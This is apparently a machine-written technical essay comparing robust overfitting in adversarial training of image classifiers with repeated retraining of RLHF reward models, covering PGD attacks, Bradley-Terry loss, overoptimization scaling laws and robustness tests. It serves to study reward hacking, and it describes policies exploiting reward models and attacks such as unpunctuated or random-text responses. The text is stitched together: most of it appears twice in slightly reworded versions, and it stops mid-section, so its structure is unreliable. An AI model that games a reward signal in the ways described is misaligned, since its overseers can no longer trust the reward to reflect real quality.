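# Robust overfitting in adversarial training and in repeatedly retrained reward models

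## Adversarial training, reward model retraining and how they correspond

Robust overfitting is a failure of adversarial training, the standard method for making image classifiers resist inputs altered to fool them. After a certain point, further training still lowers the classifier's error on attacked versions of its training images but raises its error on attacked versions of new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found it on four image datasets. On one of them, CIFAR-10, the error on attacked test images rose from a low of 43.2% to 51.4% by the end of training.

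Developers of language models run a similar loop. They use a reward model, a network that scores a language model's outputs, and sometimes find that it gives high scores to bad outputs. They collect those outputs, label them as bad, add them to the reward model's training data and train it again. The retrained reward model usually scores the collected outputs correctly. It may also have become less likely to overrate bad outputs in general, or it may have learned only the collected cases, in which case the language model will soon produce other bad outputs that score highly. The image results give a reason to worry about the second possibility, but the strength of that reason depends on how closely the two procedures match.

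### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered or built to fool a model but not a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the first ones for deep networks. They searched for the small change to an image that most increased a network's prediction error, and the network misclassified the resulting images even though they looked unchanged. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the errors were not specific to one training run. The usual illustration, which appears in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a photograph of a panda that the classifier labels correctly, shown with a copy that looks identical to a person but gets a different label.

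*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that a linear model is enough to explain why such tiny changes matter. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to give a score w·x, so adding a change η to the input changes the score by w·η. If no entry of η may exceed a small limit ε in size, the score rises most when every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. It then rises by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the total change in the score grows with n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels already has 3,072 inputs, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

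Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the loss (the number that measures how wrong the network is) responds to each input, and moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this single step raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. They then trained the same kind of network on a mixture of clean and attacked images, attacking the current version of the network each time, and the error rate on such attacks fell to 17.9%. Six years before robust overfitting was identified, they chose when to stop training by the error on attacked validation images, which was still changing after the error on clean validation images had levelled off.

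### The min-max problem and the PGD attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this practice into a general recipe. In the notation of Rice and colleagues, adversarial training tries to solve

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

In the formula, the network f with parameters θ receives a training image xᵢ plus a change δ, and ℓ is its loss given the correct label yᵢ. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any change in the permitted set Δ can cause for the current network. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters to make the sum of these highest losses over the training images small.

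If that sum were close to zero, no permitted change to any training image could fool the network. The recipe is attractive because this guarantee would cover every attack within Δ, including attacks nobody has thought of. However, Mądry and colleagues stated their goal as an average over the whole distribution of images, and a training run can only add up the images it has. Robust overfitting is possible because the sum over training images can fall while the average over the distribution does not.

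For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 of them for training, the usual Δ has a limit of 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches within that limit. It starts from a random δ and repeats two operations:

δ̃ = δ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y))

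δ ← max(min(δ̃, ε), −ε)

Each step of the attack moves every colour value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, then cuts back any value that has gone past the limit ε. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2, so without the cut a value could drift by 14. The network then takes one ordinary training step on the attacked images, so the attack on the next batch runs against a slightly different network. When an image comes up again in a later epoch (one pass through the training data), the attack starts from a new random point.

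Seven steps is a short search for the maximum loss, and the training method would be of little use if there were better attacks nearby. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but at nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% of those attacked with 20 PGD steps.

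A one-step attack does not work as a substitute at this limit. Networks trained against the fast gradient sign method overfitted to what Mądry and colleagues called "a very restricted set of adversarial examples" and showed no resistance to PGD. In a related failure, called catastrophic overfitting, a network suddenly stops resisting strong attacks during one-step training. Rice and colleagues treat this as separate from the slower deterioration they studied. The slower deterioration is measured by robust error, the share of inputs a model gets wrong when a PGD attack alters them. Robust accuracy is 100% minus robust error, and standard error is the share wrong on clean inputs.

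### Reward models and preference data

A reward model has a different job from a classifier's. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The reward model R learns to give each response a number such that the preferred responses get the higher ones. The standard training loss, which goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry, is

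−log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the two responses equally, it in effect gives each an even chance of being better, and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the preferred response 2 points higher, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it scores the rejected response 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 5 has no meaning by itself, and the reward model learns only how to rank responses of the kind it was trained to compare.

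The reward model then stands in for the people. The language model in training, called the policy and written π, writes responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes it so that the scores rise. The quantity to maximize is normally

average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the policy before this training and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from it. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. A cruder way to raise the score is best-of-n sampling: draw n responses from the unchanged model and keep the one that the reward model likes best. It too moves the distribution of outputs, by a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 6 for n = 1,000.

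Either way, the reward model scores responses that people would rarely have compared, because a search for high scores selected them. Some will be exploits, meaning outputs or types of output that score highly although they are poor. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the score usually keeps rising during training, while quality as people would judge it improves at first and then often gets worse. Overoptimization is the later stage, when the score still rises but true quality falls.

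### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

Measuring this in detail with human judges would be expensive, because every point on the curve needs many new comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, kept a tenth of these for validation, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score. The proxies were deliberately smaller because a small network cannot capture a much larger one exactly, just as no reward model captures human preferences exactly.

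The gold score followed simple curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are now constants fitted to the data, with no connection to the β that prices the KL penalty. The α term describes the early gains, and the β term describes how fast the proxy's errors eat them up. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the policy is back to the quality it started with. For reinforcement learning the peak lies at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had smaller β, so they tolerated more optimization before the gold score turned. More preference data helped as well, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance.

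Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to policies leaving the region where the proxy had training data. If longer answers are always better in the comparisons, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the policy will then write answers far longer than anyone wants. The KL penalty did not fix this, since the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it. Its effect resembled stopping training earlier, though they cautioned that this result could depend on their settings. They also did not expect their curves to describe policies that could deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the models of 2022 were not capable enough to do.

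Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their law, the achievable gain in true reward grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so multiplies the gain by about 1.4, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix the problem just by adding data. But the theory behind the law assumes that whoever picks the pairs for comparison knows nothing about their rewards. A retraining loop picks pairs where the current reward model goes wrong, so the law leaves open how much targeted data can achieve.

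### The retraining loop

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set the loop out as an algorithm. One retraining round goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. A judge marks the better one. In practice this is a person, in simulations a gold model.
3. The developers combine the new comparisons with those of earlier rounds. They can keep everything, keep only the newest, or sample some from each round.
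4. They train a reward model on the combined data, and may merge it with earlier reward models.
5. They train the policy against the result, starting either from the original model or from where the last round ended.

In Wolf and colleagues' simulations, each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Every new reward model started from the same initial network, so no parameters carried over from one reward model to the next unless step 4 merged them.

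The first step can also use a dedicated attacker. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate language model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores low. They added around 1,000 of the resulting pairs to the preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked the new model, and stopped when the attack no longer succeeded.

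Bukharin and colleagues trace the idea to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which did not test it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) made it part of a research programme. In earlier Atari experiments, an agent trained against a frozen reward model had earned more and more reward from the model while its actual game score plummeted. Leike and colleagues suspected that some such failures were adversarial examples in the ordinary sense, inputs crafted to trick a network. They therefore proposed adversarial training, the remedy that had worked best for images. Agents would search for weaknesses in the reward model, and a user would review the failures, which would then be added to the training data. Leike and colleagues cautioned that even if this fixed the problem, it might require an impractical amount of labelled data. They also noted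 that with unlimited data from the right distribution, a lookup table would do as a reward model. The scheme is therefore practical only if the reward model generalizes, so that each stored exploit protects against many others. A few thousand exploits may then suffice, whereas no feasible number would if each protected only against itself.

Gao and colleagues worked out what retraining should gain under simple assumptions. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k rounds of length d/k, and each new reward model follows the same curve, with the same α and β, measured from the point where its round begins. Adding up the rounds gives

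R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so k rounds yield an extra βd log k of gold score over a single round. The assumptions behind this deserve attention, because they have the reward model of the tenth round failing just as fast, once the policy moves away, as the reward model of the first. The policy ends up better anyway, since every round begins with a reward model whose training data matches the policy's current outputs. A gold score that climbs from round to round is therefore compatible with reward models that never become harder to exploit in general, and telling the two apart takes a test aimed at the reward model itself.

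### Three tests of robustness

Bukharin and colleagues found that several leading reward models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation and to those with random text in the middle. Suppose developers collect a thousand unpunctuated responses, label them as bad and retrain. They could check the result in three ways.

A held-out inputs test applies the attack used in training to inputs the model has not seen, in this case unpunctuated responses to new prompts. A reward model passes if it has learned to mark down missing punctuation, but not if it has only memorized the thousand stored responses.

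A held-out attack test tests the model on a type of attack or exploit that was absent from its training, such as the random text, where a rule about punctuation does not help.

In a fresh attacker test, someone trains a new attacker against the finished model and measures how often it succeeds and how much effort it needs. The attacker can use any exploit, including ones the test's designers didn't anticipate. The result should include effort because a long enough search defeats almost any network. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) let their text attacks try 256 candidate edits per step for up to 512 steps, and reported that models could look misleadingly robust when attacks were limited to less search. For reward models, Bukharin and colleagues considered the only reliable measure so far to be the number of policy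 training steps before exploitation begins.

Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting with a held-out inputs test, running PGD on test images with the same perturbation limit as in training. The worry about reward models concerns the other two tests. Nothing in training keeps a policy using last round's exploit once that exploit stops getting high reward, so Tamber and colleagues describe the policy as an adaptive adversary.

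The test on held-out inputs is also more informative about a classifier than about a reward model. For each test image, PGD searches the whole permitted set Δ afresh against the finished network. If Mądry and colleagues' conjecture is right, the attack it finds is nearly as strong as any gradient-based attack within Δ, so passing is some evidence of robustness to every attack within that limit. Passing on unpunctuated responses shows only that a reward model can handle unpunctuated responses.

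### What corresponds to what

| Adversarial training of a classifier | Retraining of a reward model | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, which outputs a class | Reward model, which outputs a score | Close, except that a score is right or wrong only next to the score of another response |
| PGD attack | Policy, or an attacker trained for the purpose | PGD uses the model's gradients; a policy can learn from scores alone |
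| Perturbation | Exploit | A perturbation has a size limit, an exploit has none |
| Correct label, copied from the original image | Correct label, supplied by a judge | Copying costs nothing; judging costs money and produces errors |
| Epoch | Retraining round | Loose: an epoch contains hundreds of small attacks and updates, a round contains one large attack and a whole training run |
| Attacked images, made anew at each step | Exploits, stored in a dataset | Weak in most retraining loops |
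| Robust error on unseen images | Rate at which unseen exploits outscore good responses | Close for a known type of exploit, undefined for "all exploits" |

The row on epochs and rounds is the easiest to misread. An epoch resembles a retraining round because the model faces new attacks in each. But a round also contains epochs, since the reward model passes over its dataset one or more times. Training a reward model too long can therefore mean either too many passes over one dataset or too many rounds of collecting exploits and retraining. The image evidence comes from repeated passes over the same images, so it applies more directly to the first case.

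### Bounded perturbations and open-ended exploits

The size limit on an image perturbation makes the set of attacks small enough to search. It also guarantees that the original label still applies, because a panda with every colour value shifted by at most 8 is still a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as a process in which the model is used to select new points for labelling, and a rule, rather than a human, labels each one by copying the label of the nearest known point.

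There is no such rule for text, since changing one word can make a correct answer wrong, and an exploit need not be a small change to an existing text. Leike and colleagues recognized that perturbations are hard to define in general, but they also expected some protection because an agent can only present inputs it manages to bring about in its environment. This gives little protection with a language model, because any string it writes becomes the reward model's input.

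A person or an automated judge therefore has to decide whether a high-scoring response is actually poor. Tamber and colleagues partly avoid this by defining failure through rankings. An attack succeeds if a rejected response, after editing, outscores the chosen one. This works as long as the edits do not improve the response. Bukharin and colleagues built their training pairs without a judge. They treated an ordinary response as better than the attacker's response because two reward models disagreed sharply about the latter. This was a reasonable assumption in their simulation, where greater disagreement between reward models went with lower gold scores among the attacker's responses (a correlation of −0.70). Among ordinary responses, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with gold scores (−0.05).

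Both features make memorization more likely. Because the number of possible exploits is unlimited, any stored collection covers only a tiny fraction of what a policy could write, and a reward model can fit the collection perfectly while learning little about the rest. When a judge mistakenly labels a good response as an exploit, no general rule about quality will reproduce that label, so the reward model can fit it only by memorizing the case or learning a false rule.

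Many exploits, however, are crude, whereas an image perturbation is invisible and has no content that a person could name. For example, a language model trained on a great deal of punctuated text can easily represent the difference between a response without punctuation and a good one. I expect the general rule to be easier to learn than a thousand separate cases.

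## Adversarial training, reward model retraining and how they correspond

Robust overfitting is a failure of adversarial training, the standard method for making image classifiers resist inputs altered to fool them. After a certain point, further training keeps lowering the classifier's error on attacked training images but raises its error on attacked new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found it on four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the error on attacked test images rose from a low of 43.2% to 51.4% by the end of training.

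Developers of language models run a similar loop with a reward model, a network that scores a language model's outputs. When they discover that it gives high scores to bad outputs, they label those outputs as bad, add them to its training data and train it again. The retrained reward model may be harder to fool in general, or it may have learned only the added cases, in which case the language model will soon produce other bad outputs that score highly. The image results give a reason to worry about the second possibility. The strength of that reason depends on how closely the two procedures match, so both need to be described in detail.

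### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered or built so that a model gets it wrong although a person would not. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the first ones for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the small change to an image that most increased a network's prediction error, and the network misclassified the resulting images even though they looked unchanged. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the fault was not specific to one training run. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a panda, which the classifier labels correctly, and a copy that looks identical to a person but gets a different label.

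*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such tiny changes matter using only a linear model. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to give a score w·x, so adding a change η to the input changes the score by w·η. If no entry of η can exceed a small limit ε in size, the score rises most when every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε stays the same however large the image is, but the total change grows with n. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, and changes to them that nobody would notice can add up to a different answer.

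Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the loss (a measure of how wrong the network is) changes with each input, then moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this single step raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. They then trained the same kind of network on clean and attacked images together, attacking the current version of the network each time, and the error rate on such attacks fell to 17.9%. Their stopping rule anticipates later work on robust overfitting. The error on clean validation images had gone flat during training but the error on attacked validation images had not, so they used the error on attacked images to decide when to stop.

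### The min-max problem and the PGD attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this practice into a general recipe. In the notation of Rice and colleagues, adversarial training tries to solve

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The network f, with parameters θ, receives a training image xᵢ plus a change δ, and ℓ is its loss given the correct label yᵢ. The inner maximization finds the change in the permitted set Δ that gives the current network the highest loss. The outer minimization adjusts θ to reduce the sum of these highest losses over the training images.

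If that sum were close to zero, no change within Δ to any training image could fool the network. The method is appealing because this would include attacks that nobody has thought of. Mądry and colleagues aimed to minimize the average loss over the whole distribution of images, but training can only minimize the sum over the images available. In robust overfitting, the loss under attack is low on the training images but higher on new ones.

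For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 of them for training, the usual Δ has a limit of 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches within that limit. It starts from a random δ and repeats two operations:

δ̃ = δ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y))

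δ ← max(min(δ̃, ε), −ε)

Each step of the attack moves every colour value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, then cuts back any value that has gone past the limit ε. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2, so without the cut a value could move by 14. The network then takes one ordinary training step on the attacked images, and the attack runs on the next batch against the slightly changed network. When an image appears again in a later epoch (one pass through the training data), the attack begins from a new random start.

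Seven PGD steps is a short search for the maximum loss, and training on the results would be of little use if much stronger attacks existed nearby. Mądry and colleagues looked for such attacks by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with nearly the same loss, so the researchers conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% of those attacked with 20 PGD steps.

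Training against a one-step attack is not a substitute for training against PGD at this limit. Networks trained against the one-step fast gradient sign method overfitted to what Mądry and colleagues called "a very restricted set of adversarial examples" and showed no resistance to PGD. A related failure, in which a network suddenly stops resisting strong attacks during one-step training, is called catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues treat it as separate from the deterioration they studied, which they measure by robust error, the share of inputs a model gets wrong when a PGD attack alters them. Robust accuracy is 100% minus robust error, and standard error is the share of clean inputs the model gets wrong.

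### Reward models and preference data

A reward model has to rank rather than classify. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The reward model R learns to give each response a number such that the preferred responses get the higher ones. The standard training loss, which goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry, is

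−log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the two responses equally, it in effect gives each an even chance of being better, and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the preferred response 2 points higher, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it scores the rejected response 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself. The reward model learns to order responses, and it learns this on the sort of responses that people happened to compare.

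The reward model then stands in for the people. The language model in training, called the policy and written π, writes responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes it so that the scores rise. The quantity to maximize is normally

average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the policy before this training and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from it. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. A cruder way to raise the score is best-of-n sampling: draw n responses from the unchanged model and keep the one with the highest score. It too moves the distribution of outputs, by a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 6 for n = 1,000.

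Either way, the reward model scores responses unlike those in its training data, because a search for high scores selected them. Some will be exploits, meaning outputs or types of output that score highly even though they are poor. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the score usually keeps rising during training, while quality as people would judge it improves at first and then often gets worse. Overoptimization is the later stage, when the score still rises but true quality falls.

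### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

Measuring this in detail with human judges would be expensive, since every point on the curve needs many new comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, kept a tenth of these for validation, and trained "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score. They deliberately made the proxies smaller than the gold model because a small network cannot capture a much larger one exactly, just as no reward model captures human preferences exactly.

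The gold score followed simple curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are now constants fitted to the data, with no connection to the β that prices the KL penalty. The α term describes the early gains, and the β term describes how fast the proxy's errors eat them up. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the policy is back to the quality it started with. For reinforcement learning the peak lies at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had smaller β, so they tolerated more optimization before the gold score turned. More preference data helped as well, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance.

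Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to policies leaving the region where the proxy had training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will then write answers far longer than anyone wants. The KL penalty did not fix this. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, and the penalty's effect resembled stopping training earlier, though they cautioned that this result could depend on their settings. They also warned that the curves might not hold for policies able to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which the models in their experiments were not capable enough to do.

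Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their law, the achievable gain in true reward grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. If K is not the bottleneck, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so multiplies the gain by about 1.4. That is a discouraging rate for fixing the reward model's exploitable errors with more data alone. But the theory behind the law assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about their rewards. A retraining loop can pick pairs where the current reward model goes wrong, so the law leaves open how much targeted data can achieve.

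### The retraining loop

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set the loop out as an algorithm. One retraining round goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. A judge marks the better one. In practice this is usually a person, in simulations a gold model.
3. The developers combine the new comparisons with those of earlier rounds. They can keep everything, keep only the newest, or sample some from each round.
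4. They train a reward model on the combined data, and may merge it with earlier reward models.
5. They train the policy against the result, starting from the original model, from where the last round ended, or from a point in between.

In Wolf and colleagues' simulations, each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Every new reward model started from the same initial network, so no parameters carried over from one reward model to the next unless step 4 merged them.

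The first step can also use a dedicated attacker. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate language model to write responses that the target reward model scores high and a second reward model scores low. They added around 1,000 pairs built from these responses to the preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the process on the new model until the attack no longer succeeded.

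Bukharin and colleagues trace the idea to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who did not implement it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made it part of a research programme. Earlier experiments with Atari games had shown that an agent trained against a frozen reward model could earn more and more reward from the model while its actual game score plummeted. Leike and colleagues suspected that some such failures were adversarial examples, inputs crafted to trick a network, and they proposed using the remedy that had worked best for images. Agents would search for weaknesses in the reward model, and a user would review the failures, which would then be added to the training data.

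They worried that even if adversarial training fixed the problem, it might need more labelled data than anyone could afford. Elsewhere in the same paper, they noted that a lookup table would work as a reward model given unlimited data from the right distribution. Whether the scheme is affordable therefore depends on generalization. A few thousand stored exploits may be enough if each protects against many others, but no affordable number will be enough if each protects only against itself.

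Gao and colleagues worked out what retraining should gain under simple assumptions. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k rounds of length d/k, and each new reward model follows the same curve, with the same α and β, measured from the point where its round begins. Adding up the rounds gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so k rounds yield an extra βd log k of gold score over a single round. The assumptions deserve attention, because under them the reward model of the tenth round fails just as fast, once the policy moves away, as the reward model of the first. The policy ends up better anyway, since every round begins with a reward model whose training data matches the policy's current outputs. A gold score that climbs from round to round is therefore compatible with reward models that never become harder to exploit in general, and telling the two apart takes a test aimed at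 the reward model itself.

### Three tests of robustness

Bukharin and colleagues found that leading reward models gave high scores to some responses without punctuation and to some with random text in the middle. Suppose developers collect a thousand unpunctuated responses, label them as bad and retrain the reward model. They could check the retrained model in three ways.

A held-out inputs test applies the attack used in training to inputs that were not in the training data, which here means testing the reward model on unpunctuated responses to new prompts. The model passes if it has learned to mark down missing punctuation rather than memorized the thousand stored responses.

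A held-out attack test uses a type of attack or exploit that was absent from the model's training, such as random text, so a rule about punctuation does not help.

In a fresh attacker test, evaluators train a new attacker against the finished model and measure how often it succeeds and how much computation it needs. The attacker can find exploits that the test's designers did not anticipate. Evaluators should report the computation because a model that withstands a short search may fail under a longer one. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) let their text-editing attacks try 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, and reported that models could look misleadingly robust when the attacks searched less. For reward models, Bukharin and colleagues considered the only known reliable measure of robustness to be how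 long policy training takes to reach exploitation.

Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting with a held-out inputs test, running PGD on test images within the perturbation limit used in training. The worry about reward models concerns the other two tests. A policy can drop the last round's exploit once it stops earning reward, and Tamber and colleagues accordingly describe the policy as an adaptive adversary.

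A test on held-out inputs also reveals more about a classifier than about a reward model. PGD on a test image runs a new search of the permitted set Δ against the finished network. If the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues is right, the result is nearly as bad for the network as any gradient-based attack within Δ could be. Passing is therefore some evidence of robustness to every attack within the limit. Passing a test on unpunctuated responses shows only that a reward model can handle unpunctuated responses.

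### What corresponds to what

| Adversarial training of a classifier | Retraining of a reward model | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, which outputs a class | Reward model, which outputs a score | Close, except that a score is right or wrong only next to the score of another response |
| PGD attack | Policy, or an attacker trained for the purpose | PGD uses the model's gradients; a policy can learn from scores alone |
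| Perturbation | Exploit | A perturbation has a size limit, an exploit has none |
| Correct label, copied from the original image | Correct label, supplied by a judge | Copying costs nothing; judging costs money and produces errors |
| Epoch | Retraining round | Loose: an epoch contains hundreds of small attacks and updates, a round contains one large attack and a whole training run |
| Attacked images, made anew at each step | Exploits, stored in a dataset | Weak in most retraining loops |
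| Robust error on unseen images | Rate at which unseen exploits outscore good responses | Close for a known type of exploit, undefined for "all exploits" |

The row on epochs and rounds is the most confusing. An epoch resembles a retraining round because both introduce new attacks. But each round also contains one or more epochs, which are passes over the reward model's current dataset. "Training too long" can therefore mean too many passes over one dataset or too many rounds of collecting exploits and retraining. The image evidence is about repeated passes over the same images, so it applies more directly to the first meaning.

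### Bounded perturbations and open-ended exploits

Limiting the size of an image perturbation makes the set of attacks small enough to search. It also keeps the label correct, because an image of a panda still shows a panda after every colour value is shifted by at most 8. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as a process where the model selects new points to be labelled and a rule that copies labels from nearby points replaces the human labeller.

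There is no such rule for text. Changing one word can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and an exploit need not be a small change to anything. Leike and colleagues recognized that a perturbation is hard to define in general, but they also pointed out that an agent can only present inputs it can bring about in its environment. This barely restricts a language model, because any string it writes goes straight to the reward model.

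Someone or something therefore has to judge whether a high-scoring response is actually poor. Tamber and colleagues partly avoid this by counting an attack as successful if a rejected response, after editing, outscores the chosen one. That works as long as the edits do not improve the response. Bukharin and colleagues built their training pairs without a judge. They treated an ordinary response as better than the attacker's response because two reward models disagreed sharply about the attacker's. This was a reasonable assumption in their simulation, where disagreement was correlated with low gold scores among the attacker's responses (−0.70). Among ordinary responses, disagreement indicated almost nothing about quality (−0.05).

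Both features make memorization more likely. Because there is no limit on exploits, any stored collection covers only a tiny fraction of what a policy could write, and a reward model can fit the collection perfectly while learning little about the rest. When a judge mislabels a good response as an exploit, no correct rule about quality would produce that label, so the reward model can fit it only by memorizing the example or learning a false rule.

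However, many reward model exploits are crude, whereas image perturbations are nearly invisible. For example, a network pretrained on ordinary text can easily represent the difference between a response without punctuation and a good one, and one rule about punctuation should be easier to learn than a thousand separate cases.

### Regenerated attacks and stored exploits

A hundred epochs of PGD training on CIFAR-10 produce five million attacked images from 50,000 originals, with practically no repeats. By contrast, the thousand or so pairs that Bukharin and colleagues added in a round stayed in the dataset unchanged, and the next reward model trained on the same text. Fixed pairs are easier to memorize. They also go out of date, because each reflects a weakness of the reward model attacked at the time, which the current model may no longer have.

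This difference matters less than it seems. Robust overfitting occurs even though PGD generates new perturbations each epoch, because the underlying images and labels stay the same. Similarly, regenerating the exploits would not by itself keep a reward model from overfitting to its prompts and good responses. Some reward model methods also don't rely on stored exploits. Tamber and colleagues perturb a copy of each response during training, using a single editing step, and penalize the reward model whenever the copy outscores the original. Their procedure is much closer to adversarial training on images, and it also depends on which attack generates the copies.

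### A hundred epochs or one

In the learning-rate schedule of Rice and colleagues, the rate first dropped at epoch 100, and the test error began to rise shortly afterwards. Many reward models, by contrast, are trained for only one epoch. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a single pass over the comparisons, because further passes quickly overfitted the reward model and noticeably worsened its validation loss. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, says that its reward models showed "high memorisation" and that their performance collapsed on a second epoch over the same data. *RLBFF* (2025) treats overfitting beyond one epoch as a known property of Bradley-Terry reward models, and allows three epochs only for generative reward models, which produce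 their judgements as text.

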